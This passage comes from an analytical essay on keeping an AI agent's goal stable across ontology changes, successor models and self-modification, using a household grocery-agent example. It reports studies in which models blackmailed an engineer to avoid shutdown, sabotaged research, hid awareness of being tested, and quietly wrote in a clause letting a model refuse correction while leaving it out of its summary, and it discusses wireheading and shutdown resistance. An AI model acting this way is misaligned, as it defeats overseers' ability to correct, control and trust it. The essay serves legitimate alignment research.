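| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

We get the scores by writing the old goal as a row of numbers and multiplying it by φ. The goal de Blanc discusses, "stand at the right end", is (0, 0, 0, 1). It becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still goes to the right end, as we would intuitively expect.

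The goal "stand on the third square" is (0, 0, 1, 0), which becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent now prefers the fourth square and values the third about half as much. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "second from the right" described the same square, so the author never had to choose between them. They describe different squares in the new corridor, and the method assigns the higher value to the one second from the right. The map tends to preserve the distance to the nearer wall, which is also why a goal of standing on the second square stays with the second square. This rule is reasonable, but if the author chose the third square because a charger stood two steps from the left wall, the agent will now stop one square past the charger.

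The good result for the right end is also weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The agent can see when it is at the right end, and its sensors are the same in both models, so the goal "make the right-end signal appear" would have carried over without any map. The method is needed for goals that distinguish between the old second and third squares, which look identical to the agent, but it gives a doubtful answer for the third.

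The middle square also shows how imperfect the simulation is. An agent that moves right from there should arrive on the fourth square, but predicting the move through the old model gives that square a probability of only 36%, the right end 50% and the middle square 14%. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the two ends, but the translation recovers the middle square only 28% of the time.

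De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and lists most of its limits himself. The method is impractical for large models, and he leaves continuous models and changes in the length of a time step to others. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, which a self-modifying agent might well replace. The hill-climbing runs ended in several different local optima, maps that no small change could improve. Different maps can give different goals, so the successor's goal could depend on the random numbers used to start the search.

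### Goals about what the agent observes

A designer can avoid translation by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward that arrives as part of its input. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a general class of utility functions over its history of interaction. For the household, "the fridge log never shows a day without milk" has the same meaning whether the agent's model counts milk in cartons or servings.

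The drawback is that the agent gains as much from controlling its input as from changing the world. Arbital notes that if AIXI wanted to see pictures of diamonds, it could build a helper that takes over its webcam and shows them to it.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this argument more precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their reasoning. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets the full reward if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore choose the box whenever

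P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists. A higher average reward *r* raises this threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as *r* does, and the agent can become more certain by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and that Ring and Orseau make an exception for agents that seek only knowledge.

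*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward a person gives from the reward the agent observes. The person judges the true state *s* and gives it the reward u(s), but the agent observes dₛ(u(s)), where dₛ represents any distortion in that state. A goal defined over the agent's inputs works as intended only if dₛ leaves the reward unchanged. The agent's actions help determine *s*, so they can also affect the distortion.

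### Goals that point to something in a learned model

Hibbard instead defines the goal over the model that the agent learns. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He can't hear them, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his model represents them, and a film about happy dogs would not change his mind about their happiness, because he knows that films are make-believe.

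In the formal version, the agent finds the most probable model *q* of its history *h*. The model has hidden states, and *z* is one possible history of them. The utility is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

which averages over what might really have happened. If milk in the fridge is worth 1 and the agent is 80% sure that there is some behind the closed door, the utility is 0.8. Taping a photograph of milk over the camera does not raise this number, because an accurate model includes the fact that the agent put the photograph there.

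The designer, however, has to write the goal before the model exists. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as text, images or a person's name and address, to match to structures in whatever model it learns. If a description matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that any error in the model becomes an error in the utility function, so the agent should recompute its utility as the model improves. Each time, it has to match the descriptions to the new model, so the original problem returns. Hibbard gives only two worked examples and does not prove that the proposal works for a broad class of agents.

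Some agents now keep an explicit ontology. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The agent keeps a description in words of the objects it has found, their types and their relations, along with a list of candidate goals, and writes a program that computes the reward. An engineer could at least read such an ontology and see when an entry disappears. But this agent works out its goal from the game and can revise its guess, whereas the household wants its goal to stay the same when the description changes.

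John Wentworth describes a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes directly, and most of what people value is latent, including the happiness of people they will never meet. People care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank those worlds. They will rank a world lower if they notice a mass grave in the pictures, so the system may learn to keep mass graves out of the news.

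Aiming at a variable's actual value may not work, because the variable may exist only in the person's model. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A system that uses that person's model will predict the world badly, but a better model contains no ghosts for the goal to refer to. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

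The first reply to Wentworth's post argues that people have long experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist, and that a system should learn how they would want such cases handled rather than rely on a general rule for matching models imposed from outside. The corridor example supports this view, since nothing in the two models shows why the author chose the third square. But the system must then be able to find the people to ask. Arbital warns that a system that defines its programmers as beings made of carbon atoms may lose track of them when its model changes.

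A commenter on Arbital's article objects that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts designers to write the definition of diamond into the model by hand. The commenter argues that a system that learned what "programmer" means from experience could relearn it the same way after adopting a new theory of physics. This is a strong objection to the AIXI-atomic example, and today's language models do learn their concepts from data, but relearning a concept does not guarantee that it will stay the same. Steven Byrnes, commenting on johnswentworth's *The Language of Bird* (2021), considers a system in which designers find a concept such as "I am being helpful" and mark it as the goal. He argues that to do original research, the system must be able to add concepts and restate its goal in terms of them, which may change the marked concept.

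### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Rebinding would be much easier if any good model of the world had to contain certain concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this is true of some concepts under specific conditions. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, about which the old and new models make the same predictions. A latent variable Λ in the old model is natural if it meets two conditions:

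- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The new model may use any latent variable Λ′ that satisfies mediation. The theorem is that Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Λ′ if and only if Λ is natural. If Λ is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is part of what they have in common. Mediation requires everything they have in common to pass through Λ′, so Λ′ must determine Λ. Conversely, the new model could use either X₁ or X₂ as Λ′, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The guarantee must cover both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ.

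Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature, the same quantity that caused de Blanc's crisis. Either of two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the gas's temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the other. A quantum model that explains what the chunks have in common must therefore contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if the model has no atoms. De Blanc's programmers could have avoided the crisis by defining temperature as what the chunks have in common.

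The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch almost always shows whether the first had more heads or more tails, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether the first batch had more heads or more tails.

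The theorem requires the old and new models to agree in their predictions, but new evidence often forces a change of ontology because the old predictions were wrong. In the corridor, the old model predicts that an agent three steps from the left wall will see the right end, while the new model predicts that it will see neither end, so the theorem does not apply to those observations. Some goals also have no natural latent to refer to. "Waste" is a poor candidate because neither a carton in the bin nor a gap on the shelf shows whether anyone would have drunk the milk. "Stock" is a good candidate because a photograph of the shelf and the shelf's weight can each reveal how much milk there is.

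Few real quantities meet the redundancy condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also study a weaker, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. A reader of their 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, illustrates this kind with a bathroom in which the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, but you still don't know it exactly. In the post, Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove that wherever a stochastic latent exists, there is also a variable that each observation nearly determines. In the bathroom, this would be roughly whether it is warm enough for the mirror to fog. A goal about that coarser variable could carry over to a new model even if a goal of exactly 21 degrees could not.

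That proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw after working through it for about 20 hours. A computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. It showed that the error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and later proofs lowered this bound to below 100. Even at a factor of 100, a total error of 0.001 bits could become 0.1 bits. The translation theorem never depended on this result, but the result makes natural latents easier to use because stochastic ones are easier to find in data.

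Work on neural networks gives some further support to the hope that models will share concepts. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that one training method recovers the world's latent variables up to a linear transformation, for a broad class of simple worlds. Ziyin and Chuang show that simplified linear networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even when their sizes and training data differ, though their proof also suggests at least six ways this can fail. A rotation preserves all the information, but if "stock" was the first coordinate in the old network, it may be a mixture of forty coordinates in the new one, which someone would still have to find.

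### Testing whether a term has kept its reference

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) describes the aim as connecting ontologies to goals so that changing the ontology does not change the goal's effect. A test should therefore compare effects in the world rather than the agent's plans. To reach the right end of the corridor from the left wall, the old agent plans three moves and the new one plans four, so the plan must change for the goal to stay the same. To test whether "the third square" still refers to the same place, someone could chalk a cross on the intended spot before the agent changes its model, then check whether the successor stops there.

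The household can do the equivalent by looking in the fridge on various days and writing down how much milk there is. It should also keep the raw photographs and shelf weights from those days, because a record that counts cartons already depends on the old ontology. Before the new version takes over, it calculates "stock" from the raw data, and the household compares its answers with what people saw.

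The test needs cases in which a term that refers to the milk gives a different result from one that refers to the picture of the fridge, such as a photograph taped over the camera or a milk carton full of water. On ordinary days, the two terms give the same results. The test also needs cases in which descriptions that used to pick out the same thing no longer do, like "third from the left" and "second from the right". One way to look for such cases is to translate each state into the other model and back, since the corridor's middle square, on which the two descriptions disagree, is also the square most likely to change in the process. A person should decide those cases, because they depend on what the author wanted, which the successor cannot observe.

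How much a pass shows about untested cases is unresolved. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of how a finite set of human answers to factual questions could fix a term's meaning in new situations, if doing so requires an understanding of human values that the answers do not contain. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence about things that only the new model can describe. The household should repeat this test for each successor, as with the test for ambiguity. If "stock" no longer matches anything in the agent's model, the agent should stop and ask.

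## Shared vocabularies and written statements for passing a goal on

Someone has to tell a successor what its goal is before the household can test whether the successor has understood it. The simplest way is to pass on the old instruction in ordinary language. Researchers have proposed more exact alternatives, including constructed languages, message formats for software agents and published dictionaries of defined terms. AI companies mostly rely on long documents in English and train each new model on them.

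### Lojban and what its grammar fixes

The constructed language Lojban is based on predicate logic and descends from Loglan, which began in 1955 as an experiment to test whether the language people speak affects how they think. Wirick (2005), in *Lojban as a Tool for Encoding Prose on the Semantic Web*, reports its designers' central claim, that every sentence has exactly one grammatical structure. English sentences often have several. "Throw out old milk and bread" has two:

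- throw out [old milk] and [bread], so the fresh loaf goes in the bin as well
- throw out old [milk and bread], so the fresh loaf stays

In a Lojban sentence, a program can always determine which things a word like "old" describes, because the language groups words in a default way unless short structure words override it.

The grammar does not settle what "old" means. Milk might be old because the date on the carton has passed, or because someone opened it a week ago. In *Semantics*, a page on the language's website, Lojban's designers write that "it is impossible to eliminate semantic ambiguity" completely, because people attach different meanings to words based on their different experiences. The language also leaves in some ambiguity on purpose. *Skami pilno* combines the words for "computer" and "user", and it can mean a person who uses computers or a computer that is itself a user.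 If the household allowed only a *skami pilno* to approve orders, another program might qualify.

Lojban helps with some kinds of underspecification. Each predicate has numbered places for the things it relates. For example, *vecnu*, the word for selling, has places for the seller, the goods, the buyer and the price. A sentence that omits the price is still grammatical, but a program can detect the empty place and ask whether there is a price limit. The program can't detect a missing detail this way if the predicate's definition has no place for it, such as when the buyer is available.

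Wirick wrote a program that converts a simple subset of Lojban into logical statements for other software to process. He assumed that another program would first translate English into Lojban without needing to know much about meaning. The milk and bread example shows why that is hard, since choosing the right grouping requires knowing that people seldom throw away fresh bread. A language model has that knowledge and can attempt the translation, but a household that cannot read Lojban will not notice how the model resolved the ambiguity. Wirick put the number of Lojban speakers in the hundreds.

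### Messages that depend on the sender's beliefs

Agent communication languages standardise how a message states its purpose and leave its content to another language. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, labels each message with a verb such as "tell" or "achieve". Other fields name the sender, the receiver, the language of the content and the ontology that defines its terms. The household's phone could send the grocery agent an "achieve" message whose content is a formula for having two litres in the fridge by Friday.

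A later standard came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international consortium. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, describe the problem that FIPA addressed, which was that agents from different vendors had no common way to communicate. Its language, FIPA ACL, defines each verb in logic. If agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ is true, the standard requires that

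Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

Here Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ, and the rest means that *i* does not believe that *j* already has an opinion about φ, whether firm or tentative. The message is meant to make *j* believe φ.

Nobody outside the sender can check Bᵢφ, that is, whether the sender believes what it reports. Suppose two grocery agents each report that there are two litres of milk. One has looked at the camera in the fridge, while the other sends the same figure every morning without looking. The messages are identical, but only the first agent could be said to follow the standard. Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge, two researchers on multi-agent systems, raised this kind of objection in the late 1990s. Access to the source code would not be enough, because an auditor would still need a rule for deciding which states of a program count as beliefs.

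Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment C(debtor, creditor, *p*, *q*) obliges the debtor to bring about *q* for the creditor if *p* happens. Suppose the agent promises that milk will arrive by Friday if the household approves the order. On Saturday, anyone who can see whether the household approved the order and whether the milk arrived on time can tell whether the agent kept its promise.

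Commitments also suit a system that replaces itself. The debtor can be a role, such as "the household's grocery agent", so whichever version fills the role on Friday is responsible for the milk. FIPA's definition instead refers to the beliefs of a particular sender, and that sender may no longer be running. But commitments work only for results that other people can observe, and an outsider has no definite way to check a promise to do one's best to avoid waste.

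### Published vocabularies and a sample goal entry

A message can name an ontology only if someone has written that ontology. Here, an ontology is a published set of terms, with definitions and rules that relate them, rather than the concepts a system has learned. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published one for robotics in 2015, as standard 1872. It builds on SUMO, the general-purpose ontology that Wirick used as the English counterpart to his Lojban one, and defines terms such as "robot" and "robot group". The standard defines a robot roughly as a device meant to act in the physical world to accomplish tasks, so the grocery agent is not one. IEEE 7007, from 2021, adds terms for ethical matters, including norms, privacy and accountability.

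Like a programming-language standard, the definitions in IEEE 7007 are outside the systems that use them, and only a committee can change them. But a shared vocabulary does not make a system follow a rule. For example, a robot could describe a privacy norm correctly in the standard's terms and then break it.

The ontology of Zuppiroli and colleagues covers an agent's goals more directly. It follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that people act on intentions, which they form from their beliefs and desires. The researchers specified what the ontology must be able to represent by listing 18 questions that it should answer. These include:

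- What goal does a given intention or plan aim to fulfil?
- Which beliefs led to a given desire?
- What justifications support it?
- When was it valid, and how has it changed over time?

The last of these is particularly useful here, because a record of every change to a goal can be checked for goal drift, an unauthorised change in the goal over several versions. How far to trust the record depends on the kind of agent. Zuppiroli and colleagues connected the ontology to SEMAS, a rule-based platform, where the agent's rules operate directly on the recorded beliefs and intentions. A language model that fills in the same record only reports its intentions, so the objection to FIPA's definitions applies again.

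The 18 questions cover a goal's reasons and dates, but not who may change the goal or what evidence would show that the agent has met it. An entry meant for a successor needs both. The entry for the household's instruction not to waste milk might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Milk is wasted when anyone pours it away or bins it. "Milk" includes oat milk. Less than 50 ml left in a carton does not count. |
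| Scope | Milk kept in the kitchen fridge, in every week when someone is at home |
| Authority | Either parent may change this entry. The agent and its successors may suggest changes but have no permission to edit the file. |
| Completion test | The goal is ongoing, so the test repeats weekly. The family pours waste milk into a measuring jug, and the week passes if the total is half a litre or less. The agent's own log is not evidence. |

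This entry closes several of the gaps in the original sentence. The agent can no longer improve its result by merging log entries, and a successor that measures in servings still has to pass a test in litres. But the entry is still too loose. The agent can have surplus cartons delivered to the cellar, which is outside the scope, so they can go sour there without counting as waste.

Few agents built on language models have a shared vocabulary for goals. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to organise groups of such agents, lists ontologies for goals and shared meanings as a direction for future work.

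### A machine language of vectors and graphs

Lojban and the IEEE standards both express meaning in words, which limits how fine a distinction they can make. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposes that AI systems should instead read and write graphs that contain embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent meaning. The graph's links would replace grammar. In "old milk and bread", a link from "old" to "milk" alone would mean that only the milk is old, while a link from "old" to the pair would mean that both are. Embeddings would replace words, so instead of "old milk", the graph could contain an embedding for milk that has been open for a week and smells slightly off.

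Drexler argues that a language built from embeddings and graphs can be strictly more expressive than any natural language. An embedding can stand for any word, and for things that words describe badly, such as a particular image. A graph can represent the structure of any sentence, and structures that no sentence has. He expects language models to translate ordinary text into this form and build a large store of knowledge that other systems can search and correct.

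The argument is convincing about what the language could represent, but passing on a goal also requires the successor to interpret the embeddings in the same way. Earlier work found that two simplified networks can learn representations that differ only by a rotation. Suppose the present model represents waste as (1, 0) and shortage as (0, 1), and its successor's representation is rotated by 90 degrees, so that waste is (0, 1) and shortage is (−1, 0). The successor would then interpret a stored goal of preventing (0, 1) as preventing waste instead of shortage, even though nobody had edited the file.

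A shared dictionary would help a system pass its goal on to a successor. Drexler notes that a system can store integers that refer to a fixed list of embeddings, and designers could train every successor to use the same list. The list would have to stay the same while the successor's understanding of the world improved, which is another form of the problem of keeping terms tied to the world.

Embeddings would also make the goal harder for people to read. Drexler expects his systems to be easier to interpret than today's "opaque" models, and the graph probably would be, since a person can follow its links. But if an embedding is useful because it captures something words cannot, no English translation of it will be complete. The household would have to rely on a translator to find out what its own agent's goal is.

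Anthropic has built a translator of this kind for the activations inside its models, which are also lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in English and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward readable or true descriptions, but the descriptions still became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

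That partly answers the objection that nobody can check a sender's beliefs from outside. But a translator good enough for an investigation might still not be good enough for passing on a goal. It could correctly report that a model is trying to reduce waste and miss that the target is *recorded* waste.

### Training a successor on a written document

The companies that build frontier models mostly state their goals for those models in ordinary language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and behaviour. It is about 20,000 words long, according to a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode about it (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Its list of authors includes "Several Claude models", so earlier versions have contributed to the statement from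 which later versions learn.

A program can follow a formal specification without training, but a constitution works only if the model trained on it then behaves accordingly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of achieving this. They used fictional scenarios in which a model can advance its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then trained it on different kinds of conversation.

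| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example behind the second row, the model turned down an opportunity much like those in the test. Training on these examples made little difference until the reasons for refusing were added, which made a large difference. To produce these reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules while it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training on the answers.

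The last row is the most encouraging sign that a goal can carry over to new situations. In its training conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Training on this advice matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. It also produced the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, which shows that the model had learned more than how to pass this test.

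Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble the ordinary text a model first learns from. Combined with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the experiment had a different baseline. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, while a conversation about unfamiliar facts may teach it that assistants make things up.

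The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. After the team trained several versions of a small model this way, the versions first trained on the constitution still did better than the one that was not. Companies train models in stages, so a goal taught early has to last through the later stages.

### How far the goal carries over

Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic, writing in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

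Kutasov and colleagues give an example in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. This is worse than an ordinary failure because the test no longer reveals the problem. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the newer methods generalise better, and their evidence supports this for the situations they tried. But Anthropic had been using those methods in its production models for months when Lindsey wrote, so they have evidently not solved the problem.

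Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn a text without applying it to itself. In one scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". The gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. A successor might therefore learn its predecessor's goal as a fact about the predecessor, and recite it accurately without adopting it. If a grocery agent learned that "the household's agent avoids waste", it would be worth checking that it still avoids waste when the shop's website addresses it as "purchasing assistant".

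Another difficulty is that the successor never learns from the constitution alone, because an earlier model writes most of the training material. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted scenarios based on sections of the constitution, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so most of the benefit came from a step in which the earlier model decided what the constitution required. Models reading the same principles often disagree, so a different model might have passed on a somewhat different goal.

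The writer of a goal statement can also change the goal. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train a model to accept correction, "even in extreme cases". In its instructions for generating the documents, Claude included an exception that nobody had requested, which allowed a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. Claude's summary of the instructions left the exception out. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, no matter how many of the documents it was trained on, although the same technique worked for other beliefs.

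This is one researcher's account, and it does not establish why Claude added the exception. When Lundqvist pressed it, Claude suggested it had probably copied a common form of the idea to make the documents sound realistic. Lundqvist suspects that Claude's own constitution influenced the wording. Either explanation would be a problem for a household that asked its current agent to write the training material for its successor. The instruction in the file would stay the same, and the change would be somewhere in thousands of generated pages.

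Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) gives a further reason why an unchanged document would not guarantee an unchanged goal. Each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training, along with many other training decisions, so the document is one influence among several. Anthropic also notes that the document cannot anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations.

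Nobody has yet followed such errors, or ambiguous terms, through several generations of models. Asking the successor to explain how it understands the goal may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a person to read.

People can read a written goal, argue about it, and compare two versions word by word, which they cannot do with trained parameters. When a goal has to pass from one model to the next, it makes sense to keep the text as the reference and treat everything generated from it as a translation that needs checking. A person, or at least a model from another company, should compare the original with the full training documents rather than a summary, which may omit an important clause. The designer should include unfamiliar situations and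 different names for the agent in the tests, and keep those tests out of the training data.

The results on reasons also suggest adding a reason field to the household's goal entry: "We don't want to pay for milk that nobody drinks." This reason applies even in the cellar, which the entry's scope excludes. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on reasons rather than putting them in a file, so their results do not guarantee that a successor would act on a written reason. It would at least give the successor, and anyone checking its work, grounds to question the delivery to the cellar.

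## Making an agent keep its goal and still accept correction

An agent could build a successor that understands its goal perfectly but pursues a different one. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that an intelligent agent would rarely do this. A change to its goal affects everything it does afterwards, and the agent has to judge that change by its current goal, so a successor with different aims usually looks disastrous. An agent that loves books, for example, would not let anyone give it the goal of burning them. Omohundro expects agents to resist shutdown for the same reason, since a chess robot that is switched off wins no more games. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would also resist being changed to play checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess.

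Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which he considers unusual. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by rewarding the agent for each moment that copy has the value zero. A utility function might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the unused parts. Or an agent might make itself value revenge and show this to its enemies to deter them.

The argument applies to agents that plan ahead to maximise a utility function, which today's language models may not have. These models can still behave in similar ways. In the fictional tests described earlier, where a model could advance its goal by unethical means such as blackmail or sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about a fifth of cases.

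### When a rational agent leaves its goal alone

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action has two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁).

The first part, ǎₜ, is what the agent does in the world. The second, uₜ₊₁, is the utility function it will use to choose its next action. If the agent selects its current utility function, it leaves itself unchanged. In another version of the model, the second part selects the next policy directly. Each step gives the agent a utility between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ, the total value of any future is at most 1/(1 − γ).

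Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives full marks to every situation. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its future moves.
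- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the moves that its modified self would really make.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 a step, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. After the rewrite, every step scores 1 and the total is 10. The agent then has no reason to play well, so suppose its play earns only 0.1 a step by the old function, or 1 in total. Counting from the next move, the three agents compare these values:

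| Agent | Keep the old function | Switch to "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the old function |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these choices hold in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to "return 1" is always optimal because it awards 1 at every step, the most any function can award.

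An ignorant agent predicts its future actions from its current policy, so it assigns exactly the same value to two actions that differ only in how they modify the agent. It may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

For realistic agents, the theorem states that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the current version acts optimally and considers a successor that would make a worse move after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected utility. Keeping the original policy would yield higher expected utility, so an optimal agent rejects the successor. The next version therefore acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies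 to each later version.

Hibbard had already shown that an optimal agent *can* leave itself unmodified. The newer theorem applies to every optimal agent of this kind, however it breaks ties, and still allows harmless changes such as faster code.

The theorem has several limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues point out. It assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. It covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor might behave badly when tested in other situations. The agent may also tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins, which changes the agent's observations but not its utility function. Finally, the utility function in the model is a mathematical function of actions and observations, so a successor cannot misread it the way it could misread an instruction like "don't waste any".

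### Small errors of choice can grow

Real agents do not choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices may be worse than the best available by up to ε. By step *t*, they prove, the agent's self-modifications may have cost it as much as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

of the value still available from that step onwards. This is an expected loss, and the worst case comes close to it.

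The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent may accept it as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the permitted loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, and more than 6 by step 40, which is all that honest play was worth. The first version still counts this loss as no more than 0.1 because it gives step 40 so little weight, but the people who have to live with the fortieth version probably care about that step. With a γ of 0.99, the permitted loss doesn't reach the full value of honest play until about step 640.

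Tětek and colleagues compare this agent with one that cannot modify itself. They assume that the unmodifiable agent stays within ε of the best choice at every step, which is reasonable if it applies the same decision procedure each time. An agent that can modify itself may switch to a less accurate procedure.

Limited knowledge has a milder effect. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For an error of 0.01 and a γ of 0.9, the bound is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 1,000. The loss does not grow because the agent judges every successor by the same utility function and never adopts one that scores lower on it. Wrong beliefs about the world and excessive impatience also cause losses that do not grow.

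Every real agent makes imperfect choices, so the growing loss is the one to worry about, although nobody has shown that real agents come near the worst case. The analysis also assumes that nobody can correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues see their result as a reason for more work on correction.

### A goal about changing goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving the agent a second goal, a metagoal, that limits how its other goals may change. In the simplest version, G(t) is the agent's goal at time *t*, *d* measures the distance between two goals, and the agent tries to ensure that

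d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

for some fixed *c* below 1. Each change must therefore be smaller than the last by at least a constant factor.

The idea comes from the contraction mapping theorem. A function F is a contraction if there is a *c* below 1 such that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) for every *x* and *y*, where d is the distance between two points. On a complete space, which is one with no missing limit points, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, where F(x) = x. Applying F repeatedly from any starting point produces a sequence that converges to this fixed point.

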